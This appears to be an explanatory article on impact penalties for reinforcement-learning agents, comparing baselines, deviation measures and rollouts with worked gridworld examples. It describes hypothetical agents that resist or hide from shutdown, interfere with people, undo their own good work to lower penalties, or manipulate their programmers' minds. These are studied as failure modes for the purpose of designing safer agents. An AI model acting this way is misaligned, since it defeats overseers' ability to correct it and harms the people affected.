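# Choosing baselines, deviation measures and auxiliary goals for impact penalties

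## What an impact penalty is and what its designer must specify

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers developed impact penalties mainly between 2015 and 2020 and tested them mostly in small simulated worlds made of grid squares.

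In the usual example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a robot must move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is the quickest. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the agent causes and the task does not require. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to anticipate each such accident.

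The list also grows with the agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) notes that a very powerful AI designed to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet. Its designer might add a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then others about happiness and liberty, and would need still more as the AI became able to affect more of the world.

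This resembles the frame problem in artificial intelligence. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that a logical description of a robot's world needs a great many axioms to state that things stay as they are, such as that a block keeps its position unless something moves it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, extend the comparison to rewards, where a designer must specify both what should change and what should not. Specifying what should change is fairly easy, since the designer built the agent for that task, but what should not change includes everything else. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this difficulty, showing that under stated conditions a safe reward function must encode a prohibitive amount of information about what people really want.

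An impact penalty replaces the list with a penalty on change in general. The justification is that people have presumably already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat the penalty as a coarse approximation to the missing part of the reward. Because it is coarse, it also discourages changes that everybody would welcome.

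### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A state describes the world at one moment: where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the state and action determine how likely each next state is. The agent then receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and learning consists of improving that rule. The last part of the standard model is a discount factor between 0 and 1, usually written γ (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, so an agent with a discount factor below 1 prefers to finish sooner.

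The value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows a given policy. A Q-value is the total it can expect if it first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that at least one policy achieves the highest possible value in every state at once. The value of a state under such a policy is called its optimal value, and it is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from there.

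Optimal values matter for impact penalties because a designer can compute them for goals the agent is not pursuing. For example, the goal of putting flowers in the vase has a positive optimal value while the vase is intact and a value of zero once the vase breaks beyond repair, whatever the robot's actual task is. In this setting, the optimal value is called attainable utility.

The no-op is a special action that means doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In a gridworld, the no-op is just another available action. Outside gridworlds, doing nothing is not so well defined, as Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, conceded in an interview on the podcast AXRP. For example, a robot that suddenly stops acting while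 holding a heavy box is hardly being passive.

### The formula and its slots

With these terms Krakovna and colleagues write the reward that the agent receives at time step *t* as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Other papers write the weight as λ or μ.

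The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares with the actual one. It could be the world as the agent found it, as it would be now had the agent never acted, or as it would be had the agent skipped only its last action. A baseline need not be desirable. In a comment under her post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) (Krakovna's name on the forum LessWrong) describes it as what happens by default. The baseline is meant to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. Two of the three possible baselines are worlds that never came about, so somebody has to predict them. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, therefore count the agent's model of the world as a further part of the problem.

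The deviation measure turns the difference between the two states into a number. It might add up the changed features of the world, measure how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, or compare what the agent could still achieve from each state.

A measure of the last kind can require auxiliary goals. These are reward functions that the agent is not asked to pursue, but the penalty depends on changes in how well it could pursue them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) has the designer supply a finite set of these goals. It does not assume that the set contains the reward function the designer should have written, and its experiments use randomly drawn goals.

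The last thing the designer must specify is the penalty weight, which sets how heavily impact counts against task reward. If the two are in different units, the weight also converts between them. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

### The vase and the omelette

An obvious objection to penalizing change in general is that tasks consist of changing things. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. One agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both would do something irreversible by default, but only the first can finish its task without doing so. A strict rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for cooking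 it. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

With a suitable penalty weight, the agent spares the vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that reaching B earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the straight route takes four steps while the route around the vase takes six. The discounted reward is then 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 0.815, by the straight route and 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 0.735, by the longer one, so breaking the vase gains the agent about 0.08. If the discounted deviation from a broken vase adds up to 0.5 over the whole run, any penalty weight above roughly 0.16 makes the detour the better choice. Now suppose that an omelette also earns a reward of 1 and takes four steps, and that the discounted deviation from the broken eggs also adds up to 0.5. The agent can't make an omelette without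 breaking eggs, so its only alternative is to forgo the full 0.815, and it will still cook at any weight below about 1.6.

Every weight between those two figures gives the right behavior in both kitchens and corridors. But the formula has no term for whether a change is necessary, so it separates the two cases only by how much the agent would lose by avoiding the change. If the way around the vase took forty steps, the weight would have to exceed about 1.37 to protect it, and the usable range would shrink to almost nothing. A side effect therefore counts as avoidable only if the agent would lose less by avoiding it than it would lose to the penalty. By choosing the weight, the designer sets that threshold for every side effect at once, including those that nobody has thought of.

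### Two purposes

Researchers have wanted impact penalties for two different reasons, and a choice that serves one may do little for the other.

The modest reason for an impact penalty is to prevent ordinary damage, such as broken vases, spilled paint, or files that an agent needlessly deletes while removing a computer virus. Such damage has become a more practical concern as language models have begun to act through software tools. A filter can block a harmful sentence, but, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes, it cannot undo a deleted file or a sent email. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links the safety of these agents to earlier reinforcement-learning work on penalizing an agent for making states unreachable.

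The more ambitious reason to penalize impact is to keep an agent with a wrong reward function correctable and to limit its power. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does, and then correct the function. Correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked the equipment that the right goal needs, and designers can't make the correction at all if the agent prevents it. For example, a factory robot that foresees its shutdown and hides has damaged nothing and kept all its abilities, but its designers can no longer correct it. For this purpose, a gain in the agent's abilities can be as worrying as a loss.

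In his comments under Krakovna's post, Alexander Turner separated the two aims. He wanted impact measures to stop catastrophic power-seeking first, and he thought that preventing a superhuman agent's side effects was "a lost cause" otherwise. He also expected the aims to need different information. Limiting power, if it has a clean solution, should not require telling the agent what people care about. A full solution for side effects would, because people value pigeons and cats differently, and because a vase that breaks on the far side of the planet may never affect what the agent can achieve. Krakovna replied that she would like to use as little such information as possible but doubted that it could be avoided entirely. She suggested that agents might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

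She herself links the two aims more closely. On AXRP she said that many imagined catastrophes are side effects. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might convert the Earth into them. On this view, low impact is a minimal form of alignment with human values. The agent avoids the outcomes people least want, even if it fails to do what they want. This is attractive because "low impact" might be much easier to specify than human values in full. But she agreed that a measure with no information about human preferences probably could not be useful. The advantage over learning human values outright therefore depends on how little of that information a penalty needs, and she said she was unsure that the problem became any easier.

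Others have proposed narrower uses. The uses listed in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* include an extra precaution when testing a possibly dangerous AI, and a limit on the influence of early systems that have one restricted job. More recently, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a penalty of Turner's type one of five ranked components of an agent's objective, below deference to humans, a working off-switch and truthfulness, but above task reward. The weights are so far apart that no amount of task reward can outweigh a violation of a higher component. This suits an agent that must stay under control, but it rules out the trade between impact and task reward that allowed the omelette.

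### From one formula to separate choices

Armstrong and Levinstein, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the approach its basic form:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here *u* is the utility the AI gets from its goal, *R* measures its impact, and μ is the weight. They required *u* to have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach, while *R* has none, so that the AI could not offset an enormous impact with an even greater success. They compared the world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's impact is then the difference between the world expected if the signal gets through and the world expected if it does not. Krakovna credits their paper with introducing this comparison with inaction.

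Amodei and colleagues introduced the idea to machine-learning researchers under the name "impact regularizer". They considered penalizing the agent for its distance from the initial state, but saw that it would then also resist all changes from other sources, including nature and other people. Comparing against a passive policy seemed better to them. They also warned that the result could depend heavily on how the world is described. For example, a spinning fan can be described as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

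Krakovna and colleagues proposed dividing the penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure that a designer can choose separately. They wanted to find the source of bad incentives that the penalties themselves create. Interference means stopping changes that the agent did not cause, such as a person eating a meal, to lower the penalty or raise an auxiliary reward. Offsetting means undoing the effects of the agent's own earlier actions to return to the baseline. They traced both incentives to the choice of baseline. They also found that the deviation measure causes a different fault, which is that some penalties are as large for one broken vase as for a hundred. Because the baseline and deviation measure are separable, an experimenter can replace one, keep the other and see which incentive disappears. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a conveyor-belt world designed for such tests.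 An agent without any penalty already behaves correctly there, so any misbehavior must come from the penalty.

Turner and colleagues adopted the division, and Lindner and colleagues later treated the weight as a third decision. The scheme is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same three baselines and uses the one that replaces only the agent's last action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes methods for avoiding side effects as penalties on deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

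## Baselines fixed at the start: the original state, or a world in which the agent never acted

The simplest baseline is the starting state, so $s'_t = s_0$ at every time step and the agent is penalized for any difference between the present world and the one it started in. This baseline doesn't require predicting what would otherwise have happened, because the agent can record $s_0$ when it starts. Methods for safe exploration, which try to keep an agent from doing damage while it is still learning, already used this comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe some of these methods, in which the agent learns a second policy for resetting the world and that policy is rewarded for reaching states like those in which the agent usually starts.

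### The assumption that the world is already in order

The starting state is a sensible standard only if people have already arranged the world as they want it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) works out what follows from this assumption. In its example, Alice has been using a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and a robot arrives later and finds the vase intact. Relatively few ways of moving around the room would have left it intact, so the robot can infer that Alice was taking care not to break it. The robot can infer much less about whether she minded walking on the carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

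A starting-state penalty skips this inference and protects everything in the starting state alike. Shah and colleagues tested the difference by adding a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot's task was to reach a purple door. One agent received a penalty for every change from the room's starting features, which included the train's position. That agent broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. Their own algorithm simulates the histories that could have led to the starting state and estimates which reward Alice was pursuing. It learned that broken trains are bad but gave no weight to the train's position, which did not help explain how the room came to look as it did.

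In another room, a train stops after ten time steps unless somebody puts in a fresh battery. Alice began with two batteries and used one, so the robot finds one battery left and the train running. An agent with the starting-state penalty is penalized for using the last battery, so it lets the train stop unless the task reward includes keeping the train running and the penalty weight is small. Alice had kept the train running, which takes continual work, and the penalty discourages that work. The algorithm inferred from the missing battery that she wanted the train to run, and its robot delivered the remaining battery to the train.

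But this kind of inference needs evidence. When the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival didn't show that she wanted it intact, so the algorithm let the robot walk over it. The agents with penalties spared the vase. Protecting everything alike is crude, but it also protects things whose importance can't be inferred from the starting state.

### Interference

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues built a small world in which the agent can interfere with a person instead of a toy train. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, carrying a dish toward a hungry diner, who eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. It can take the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or removes it from the belt by walking through its square.

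An agent without a penalty has no reason to touch the diner's dish of sushi. But when the researchers added a penalty for lost reachability or changed attainable utility, measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish away. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it. As Krakovna explained on AXRP (2021), the agent then receives the same penalty as if it had destroyed the sushi itself. Any scheme that rewards an agent just for having many options has the same fault, because other people use options up.

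The unreachability measure did not produce this behavior, but only because the dish can never return to the start of the belt. The starting state is therefore out of reach whatever the agent does, and the penalty stays at its maximum throughout. The DeepMind summary *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* acknowledges that unreachability passes this test "arguably, for the wrong reason".

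Switching the agent off is also a change that people make to the world. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner considered comparing each possible next state with the current one, an approach closely related to the starting-state baseline. He liked the idea but expected it to give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. A running agent that could keep running loses a great deal of attainable utility if it lets somebody switch it off.

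### A formal test for interference

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference, which Krakovna had for some time been able to explain only by example. The definition assumes that an agent should depart from a default policy, such as doing nothing, only to complete its task. Interference is a departure for any other purpose.

To test for it, one sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, the term meant to discourage side effects. (A penalty is a negative auxiliary reward.) The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

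$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

An interference incentive exists if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ beats the default policy $\pi'$:

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

With no task to complete, nothing could justify a departure from the default, so any gain from departing must come from the auxiliary reward.

The paper's smallest example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the agent starts in $x_0$. Action *a* moves the agent to $x_1$ permanently, and action *b* keeps it in $x_0$. The default policy always takes *a*. One can think of $x_0$ as the dish on the belt, $x_1$ as the empty plate, and *b* as stopping the diner.

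The auxiliary reward in this example is for being able to complete a possible future task, which is to reach either $x_0$ or $x_1$. The designer gives these tasks the weights $F(0)$ and $F(1)$. In $x_0$, the agent has already reached $x_0$, which is worth 1, and could reach $x_1$ one step later, which is worth $\gamma$. In $x_1$, it has reached $x_1$ but can never reach $x_0$. Apart from a common factor, each step therefore earns

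$$F(0) + \gamma F(1) \ \text{ in } x_0, \qquad F(1) \ \text{ in } x_1$$

Staying in $x_0$ scores higher whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. The left side is the value of keeping the task of reaching $x_0$ possible, and the right side is the value lost by reaching $x_1$ one step later. With equal weights and a discount factor of 0.99, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.005. If the common factor includes no extra scaling, the default policy collects a total of about 0.505 and the interfering policy 0.995. The incentive to interfere disappears only if the designer gives $x_0$ less than about 1% of the total weight.

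This auxiliary reward has no baseline. Using the starting state as the baseline does not help, because that state is $x_0$, so the agent receives no penalty for staying there and a penalty for every step it spends in $x_1$. The same is true of the unreachability measure, which confirms that its good behavior in the sushi restaurant was an accident.

Later researchers have mostly dropped the starting-state baseline for this reason. Naiff and Goel dismiss it because they see no real-world use for an agent that forces its surroundings back to how they were. It remains reasonable where only the agent changes the environment.

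### Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

The initial inaction baseline at time *t* is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a simulation with a no-op, one computes it by applying the no-op *t* times from $s_0$. In the sushi restaurant, the diner eats the sushi in the baseline world as well, so the agent receives no penalty when the real diner eats it.

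Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes interference when the outcome of each action is certain. An agent that does nothing stays in the baseline state, so its penalty is zero at every step. If the penalty can never be negative, no other policy can have a lower one, so the default policy of doing nothing always passes the formal test. Krakovna and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their reward for future tasks, after adding a default policy to it.

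Chance complicates this. In their example, a person walks into the agent's room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not prevent the accident in those cases, or break the vase itself in the other 90%. In a baseline averaged over both possibilities, the vase has a 90% chance of being intact, so the agent would still gain by stopping the person. The right comparison is with what would have happened on that occasion without the agent's actions. A simulator can provide this by replaying the same random numbers without those actions, but the researchers did not see how to obtain it outside a simulator.

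### What "doing nothing" means

Researchers have defined inaction in two ways. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. Most later work, including that of Krakovna's group, uses a world in which the AI is on but always takes the no-op. The difference matters because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there, as Lindner and colleagues point out. For example, people walk around a motionless robot, and its owner may call the manufacturer.

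To exclude such effects, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed sealing the AI in a box that would hide from people whether the AI was running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions. They also noticed that if the start signal failed, the AI's designers would probably grow suspicious and try again. The baseline world, which was supposed to lack the AI, would then soon contain it and be a poor comparison for measuring impact. They referred to possible ways of making the AI ignore these later attempts but did not develop them in the paper.

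The no-op reading avoids these puzzles, but it can produce a disastrous baseline. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes control of a moving car from a human driver. If the agent does nothing from then on, the car crashes, so the baseline includes a crash and the agent receives a penalty for driving safely. If nobody had switched the agent on, the human would presumably have kept driving.

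Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna's group asks only that it show what happens by default. When a reader of Krakovna's post asked whether a baseline should count deaths that the agent could have prevented, she answered that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. That is a fair account of responsibility, but it does not fit the car example. The default crash would happen only because the agent had taken the wheel, so it is hard to say the agent did not cause it.

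Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the null action with a default policy that is safe but does the task poorly, and then improving on it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes another possible default, an agent that hands every decision to a human, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 for judging performance. Either default would keep the car on the road. But the designer would need a safe driving policy or an available driver, and an impact penalty was meant to reduce the need for such preparations.

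The initial inaction baseline also conflicts with standard reinforcement learning, which assumes that the current state contains everything the agent needs to predict what comes next, including its rewards (the Markov property). With this baseline, the penalty for being in a given state also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. Krakovna proposed two remedies. A designer could pick one state at random from the simulated future without the agent and use it as the baseline throughout, or could apply a single penalty at the start by comparing a simulated run of the agent's policy with a simulated run of no-ops. The single penalty requires a complete model of the environment, while the randomly picked baseline requires only predictions of what happens when the agent does nothing.

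### Offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor-belt world to show what goes wrong with this baseline. The belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The agent should then leave the vase off the belt, but in the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation.

Suppose, for example, that 15 steps remain when the agent takes the vase off the belt, and that the penalty is 1.5 for each step in which the world differs from the baseline. For simplicity, assume the world matches the baseline again as soon as the vase is back on the belt, and ignore discounting.

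| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and leaves it safe | 50 | 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Takes it off, puts it back after two steps | 50 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 47 |

The agent rescues the vase, collects its reward and then sends the vase to be smashed. Changing the penalty weight doesn't make it leave the vase safe. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, putting the vase back still scores higher, 49.98 to 49.85, and with a penalty above 25 per step, the agent no longer rescues the vase at all. A different deviation measure can help in this world, since rescuing the vase is reversible and a measure that penalizes only irreversible losses never penalizes it.

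The sushi belt and the vase belt work in almost the same way. Each carries an object toward its destruction, and the agent could prevent that. People want the sushi eaten and the vase saved. Under the starting-state baseline both objects should survive, which is wrong for the sushi, and under the initial inaction baseline both should perish, which is wrong for the vase. Neither baseline can distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies in what people want.

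Arbital's *Low impact*, an early page on a wiki about AI alignment, describes offsetting by a much more powerful agent. In one example, an AI cures cancer and then, to keep its impact low, makes sure that the world's annual number of deaths stays what it would have been without the cure. In another, an AI alters its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. Both cases are speculative, but they follow the same logic as the vase example. They also show that even if a baseline removes the incentive to interfere with independent events, it can still give an agent reasons to control people whose behavior the agent has changed.

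The comparison is even harder in real environments, because small disturbances grow. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic system such as the weather, almost any action leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all. A light penalty lets it act, but real damage may go unnoticed among the accidental differences.

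### When undoing an effect is right

An agent should sometimes undo what it has done. In the example that Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2020, an agent has to go to a shop and must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door behind it, which offsets its earlier action of opening it. The initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to do so, because in the baseline world the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. (The baseline that replaces only the last action fails here.)

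They proposed to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting by asking whether the effect being offset is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, and a broken vase at home is not part of that errand, so the agent should offset the effects of opening the door. In the other task, the goal is to save the vase on the belt, so the agent should not undo the rescue.

Naiff and Goel observe that people may have built plans on a change the agent made long ago, so reversing it could seriously harm them. The initial inaction baseline does not account for this. Suppose an agent once diverted a stream and a village has since grown up on the dry land. The baseline still has the stream in its old bed, so the agent would lower its penalty by putting the stream back.

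Exempting every consequence of completing the task from the penalty could exempt harmful ones. Arbital discusses this using the example of an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not interfere with their eyesight to prevent this. But if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread also follows from completing the task and would be exempt too. People accept that they will notice the pink cars but don't accept the spread of the machines, so telling the two kinds of consequence apart seems to require some of the knowledge of human values that an impact penalty was meant to avoid needing.

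### Rewarding the task for as long as it stays done

Krakovna and colleagues preferred to put this knowledge into the task reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step in which the vase is off the belt, rather than once for taking it off. They argued that this is a reasonable demand on the designer, since specifying what the agent should do includes specifying which effects belong to the task.

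In the invented example, the designer could spread the reward of 50 over the 15 remaining steps, at about 3.33 a step. Leaving the vase safe still yields 27.5 after penalties. Putting it back after two steps now yields only about 3.7, because the reward stops along with the penalty. The remedy works as long as the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5 per step, the agent would never pick up the vase.

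Lindner and colleagues raised three objections, including that states in which the task is done can contain side effects and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept those side effects. In the example, the agent gains about 1.83 for each step with the vase off the belt, so it would tolerate any continuing damage with a smaller penalty per step. With a single reward of 50, it would at least have a reason to end the damage after collecting the reward.

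They also object that many tasks have no finished state. A robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers never reaches a state that the designer could go on rewarding. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. This last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants an impact penalty to keep an agent correctable, since the remedy for offsetting would then work against that purpose.

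Their account of why offsetting happens suggests that rewarding the AI for preserving a result protects only the results the designer has named. People usually want a task done for its consequences, and in all but simple tasks a designer cannot attach a reward to each one. A reward for every day on which cancer remains cured would keep the AI from bringing cancer back. But the fall in deaths would still count as a deviation from the baseline, and the AI could still gain by offsetting it.

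Where no suitable task reward is available, Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt and received its reward of 50, its actions are compared with doing nothing from then on. The vase would stay safe in that case, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there. On the way to the shop, the agent has not yet received its reward, so the baseline is still a house with its door shut, and the agent still has a reason to close the door. The method assumes that rewards are rare and given only for real achievements, with no small intermediate rewards to guide learning. If rewards are more frequent, the baseline restarts more often and the agent has reason to undo fewer of its past actions.

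## The stepwise inaction baseline and delayed effects

The stepwise inaction baseline restarts the comparison after every action. Turner and colleagues introduced it to stop agents from offsetting. Suppose the agent is in state $s_{t-1}$ and takes an action that leads to $s_t$. To find the baseline, the designer goes back to $s_{t-1}$ and applies the no-op instead. The resulting state is

$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$$

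where the number in brackets marks the last time step that the two worlds share. For the initial inaction baseline, that number is always 0. Here it moves forward with the agent, so everything the agent did before its last action has happened in both worlds and cancels out. The agent receives a penalty for an effect only at the step that causes it, which is also when it receives any reward for that effect.

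In the conveyor-belt example, an agent that rescues the vase and then leaves it alone now gets 50 − 1.5 = 48.5. Putting the vase back is a second departure from doing nothing, so it adds another penalty of 1.5 and lowers the total to 47.

Doing nothing has a penalty of zero at every step, because the actual state and the baseline state are the same. An agent in the sushi restaurant therefore gains nothing by interfering while the diner eats. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopted this baseline in 2025 because it counts each effect once and does not penalize inaction.

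Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people: it already does (starting state), processes already under way will bring this about (initial inaction), or people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does (stepwise inaction). For example, suppose the agent diverted a stream and a village has since grown up where the stream used to run. The stepwise baseline includes the village, so the agent has no reason to put the stream back and would receive a penalty for flooding the village if it did.

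### Effects that arrive later

Comparing one step at a time can miss harm that takes more than one step to appear. Suppose the agent lets go of a vase at the top of a tower. One step later, the vase is falling in the actual world and safe in the baseline world, but it is whole in both. At the next step, the baseline starts from a falling vase, so the vase falls in both worlds. When the vase shatters, the penalty is zero, because it would have shattered even if the agent had skipped its latest action.

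How much harm escapes the penalty depends on the deviation measure. If the agent drops a vase, a measure of what the agent could still achieve penalizes this immediately, because no later action can save the vase. But if the agent puts the vase on a conveyor belt, it could still take the vase off at the next step, so its abilities barely change. It can then do nothing, without penalty, until the vase breaks. Turner and colleagues, who illustrate the problem with an off-switch, attribute it to optimal values, which assume that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on. A one-step comparison therefore gives too small a penalty when the agent could bring about the other outcome a step later.

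With inaction rollouts, the designer fixes this by simulating a run of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then comparing the two futures. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first future and stays whole in the second, so the agent receives a penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase down.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single moment. In their experiments, the agent simulates its action followed by no-ops up to time step 9 and compares attainable utilities at that step. This is simple to compute, and the exact length of the rollout didn't matter as long as the relevant events had time to happen. But their episodes lasted at most 20 steps. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a comparison at one moment misses any effect that comes later. It also misses any harm that has ended by then.

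Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the rollouts at every future step and give later steps less weight. Let $V_x(s)$ be the value of state $s$ for some purpose $x$, such as pursuing an auxiliary goal or reaching a particular state. The rollout value of $s_t$ is

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average over the simulated future. The penalty then depends on the differences between $RV_x(s'_t)$ and $RV_x(s_t)$ instead of those between the present values.

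If the outcome of each no-op is certain, the agent doesn't need to simulate the whole future each time. Writing $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing, the sum becomes

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s))$$

The rollout value of a state is therefore a mixture of its present value and the rollout value of the next state. (In the paper, the last term has an additional factor of $1-\gamma$, which does not follow from the sum.) If nothing moves by itself, $I(s)$ is just $s$, and the rollout value equals the ordinary value, as it should.

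Suppose the value is 1 while a vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the agent's action causes the vase to break *n* steps later, the discounted sum gives a deviation of 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, while a single comparison nine steps ahead gives 1 if the vase has broken by then and 0 otherwise.

| The vase breaks after | Single comparison, nine steps ahead | Discounted sum |
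|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1 | 0.90 |
| 20 steps | 0 | 0.36 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 0.006 |

The discounted sum gives every effect some weight, but it penalizes a distant disaster very little. The discount factor, which a designer may have chosen to make the agent finish its task promptly, also determines how much delayed harm counts.

Looking further ahead creates another difficulty, because harmless differences grow as well. Lindner and colleagues warn that in chaotic systems this affects the stepwise baseline too, since two simulated futures that begin only one action apart may soon have different weather. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all disturbances that the agent did not cause. If moving a box changed the day of a storm but not the chance of one, the change would not count as an impact. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

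### Paying for harm in advance

Rollouts ensure the agent is penalized for delayed harm, but they don't always give it a reason to prevent that harm. An example is the errand to the shop, where the wind knocks over a vase if the front door stays open. Krakovna and colleagues analyzed this case as a small decision process in 2020.

At home, the agent considers opening the door. In the rollout that follows this action, the agent does nothing more, so the door stays open and the vase breaks. In the baseline rollout, the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. The agent therefore receives a penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline starts from a house with an open door. Doing nothing would now lead to a broken vase, so walking away and letting the vase break adds no further penalty.

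Suppose reaching the shop earns a reward of 1 and the predicted loss of the vase incurs a penalty of 0.5. This example ignores discounting and any other effects of the door.

| After opening the door, the agent | Penalty for opening it | Penalty for the next action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it open | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Closes it, if only losses count | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, but a step later |
| Closes it, if every change counts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, and a step later |

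Closing the door never improves the total. If the measure counts every change, the agent even receives a second penalty for saving the vase, because an intact vase is now a departure from what would have happened. Adjusting the penalty weight doesn't help, because the agent stays at home if the penalty for the vase rises above 1, and at any lower penalty it goes out and leaves the door open.

Krakovna gives a more alarming example. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light along the way. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed by default, so doing nothing means running the light and hitting the pedestrian. The rollout includes this collision when the agent first accelerates, so the agent receives the same penalty then whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, the collision is part of the baseline, so driving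 on adds no penalty, while braking would probably add a further one.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the car would still be standing at A and the pedestrian would be unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake, just as it has a reason to close the door.

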